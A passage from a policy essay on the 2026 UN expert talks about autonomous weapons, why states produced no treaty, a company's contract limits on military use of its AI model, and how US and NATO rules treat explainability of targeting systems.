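Delegates discussed these words again at the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records part of the debate. Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as a basis for human control and accountability, and Peru wanted all three in the final text. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with many of these weapons, defended predictability and reliability as common sense, arguing that any responsible user would want them.

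Australia was willing to accept "predictable" and "explainable" if the text qualified them with "adequately" or "sufficiently." Singapore supported this and noted that some delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, still had questions about how predictable and reliable a weapon must be. Some qualifier is probably necessary, because even artillery shells aren't perfectly predictable. But if the text doesn't define what level is adequate, each state can decide that its own weapons already meet the requirement.

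Britain made the most interesting proposal on opacity, which was that a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using it. The deleted clause had covered only the weapon's effects. A crew can explain a missile's effects by saying that it hit a truck and that the blast broke windows 50 metres away, even if nobody knows why the missile selected that truck. To explain its behaviour, they would have to say something about how it selected the truck.

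Britain also suggested dropping "traceable". It argued that in technical use the word means reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, not finding an accountable person, and so overlaps with explainability. But an investigator can reconstruct an output exactly without being able to explain it.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, contains a summary by the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, which includes a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of a weapon in different circumstances but doesn't mention explainability. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

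#### How much the text would change

The text covers a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explains that this depends on what the weapon can do, not what it was designed to do. The definition could therefore cover a drone that can attack by itself, even if an army normally has a person approve each attack. It would not cover software that produces names for a commander, so it leaves out the city's list. ICRC (2026) called the definition essential and urged states not to narrow it.

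Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law, and that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training data. If other states read the text the same way, companies and armies could keep their systems as secret as before, even from governments that must rely on one another's assurances.

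### Why there is no treaty

Support for negotiations has grown. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports that by August more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. When the General Assembly voted in October, only five states opposed negotiations and nine abstained.

But the Convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision that all the others support. At its conference in Geneva in November, about 100 countries backed regulation, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, Africanews reports. The states agreed to spend up to two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. Countries may propose either binding or voluntary rules, according to Mother Jones. The Red Cross had wanted states to draft a treaty within a year.

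Russia had given its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September, arguing that existing law already applies fully to weapons with AI, that nobody has made a convincing case for further prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepts that people should control the weapons but thinks each state should decide how. The United States also says existing law is enough.

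Austria replied that the technology is advancing too quickly for states to wait, and that without common rules each country will interpret the law differently. Russia is right that the law of war covers new weapons without naming them, but its position is weakest where the law is unclear, for example on how much a commander must know about a system before she relies on it. If each state decides this for itself, one could require analysts to find independent evidence while another lets them rely on a glance at a score, and both could claim to keep humans in control.

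China's position is harder to classify. In September it welcomed the experts' report and said it supports continuing to develop rules within the Convention, by consensus, but in October it abstained. It could support a future treaty, or it could prefer a forum where any state can block one.

The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the November outcome a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere by majority vote, as they did with landmines. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but the states with the most advanced weapons could stay out. Russia has said that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive.

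### Limits set by a company

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to set a limit that governments had not. Its contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, as the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* recounts.

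Anthropic's stated reasons, as reported by NDTV, are that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better models could solve the reliability problem, so that part of the limit might lapse as Claude improves. The second reason could still apply, but it concerns whether the decision is delegated to a machine. Neither reason requires that a person be able to explain why the system chose a target.

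The limit also didn't cover decision support. The American military used Claude in its operations in Iran, reportedly to rank targets. The contract would have allowed that use as long as a person gave approval, no matter how much the ranking influenced who died.

#### Should suppliers be able to refuse?

A supplier may know better than its customers how its model fails, and if it can refuse to sell the model for a dangerous use, soldiers and civilians have some protection until the law covers that use. But voters don't choose the managers of an AI company, and a government has good reason to worry about a supplier that could disable software in the middle of a battle. A company's limits also protect nobody if its competitors will sell without them.

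NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

This doesn't obviously forbid a supplier from putting conditions on the use of its model, since a contract clause that rules out autonomous weapons doesn't give the supplier a way to turn the model off. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Under the CFR commentary's narrower reading, the memorandum settles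 who controls a system once the military has it, but leaves what autonomous weapons may do to the revised directive.

The rule against unapproved changes helps an army know which version of a model it has tested, even if it can't explain how the model works. If a supplier could update the model without telling the army, good test results might apply only to a version no longer in use.

### How close any rule comes to a limit on opacity

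| Rule | Does it ask for explanation? | Does it prohibit a use of force? | Does it cover software that recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, where "appropriate" | No | Only as part of a weapon |
| NSPM-11 | No | No | Yes |
| American targeting doctrine, 2026 | Not in the passages made public | Not in the passages made public | Yes |
| Senate committee's defence bill (draft) | It asks for records of target-selection "logic" | Nuclear launch decisions by AI | Unclear |
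| NATO principle | Yes, "appropriately" | No | Yes |
| United Nations draft, December 2025 | It asks for understandable controls and known limitations | Autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit | No |
| Anthropic's contract | No | Fully autonomous weapons | No |

The prohibition in the United Nations draft comes closest to a categorical limit. It would apply even to a weapon with a good average score in tests if the crew still couldn't foresee what the weapon would do where they wanted to use it. It could therefore keep many opaque weapons out of crowded cities. But because it limits unpredictability, an opaque weapon would comply if tests showed clearly enough how it behaves. The prohibition isn't part of any treaty, although states such as Turkey regard the draft's firmest requirements as restatements of duties they already have.

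The explainability clause in the American directive addresses opacity more directly, but the word "appropriate" lets officials decide that a particular weapon needs little explanation. Simply deleting that word would be a mistake, because the clause could then rule out a ship's interceptor that uses a neural network to recognise missiles.

Neither rule would stop a commander from bombing a man because software gave him a score of 94. That limit fits better in targeting doctrine, because doctrine covers the choice of targets whether the software runs in a weapon or on a server, and an army can change it without a treaty. American doctrine already includes a warning to staff against relying too heavily on AI. An added sentence could require enough other evidence to justify attacking a person without the score. The Joint Staff could later delete that sentence as quietly as it made the changes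 in April, which is a good reason for Congress to put the requirement into law.
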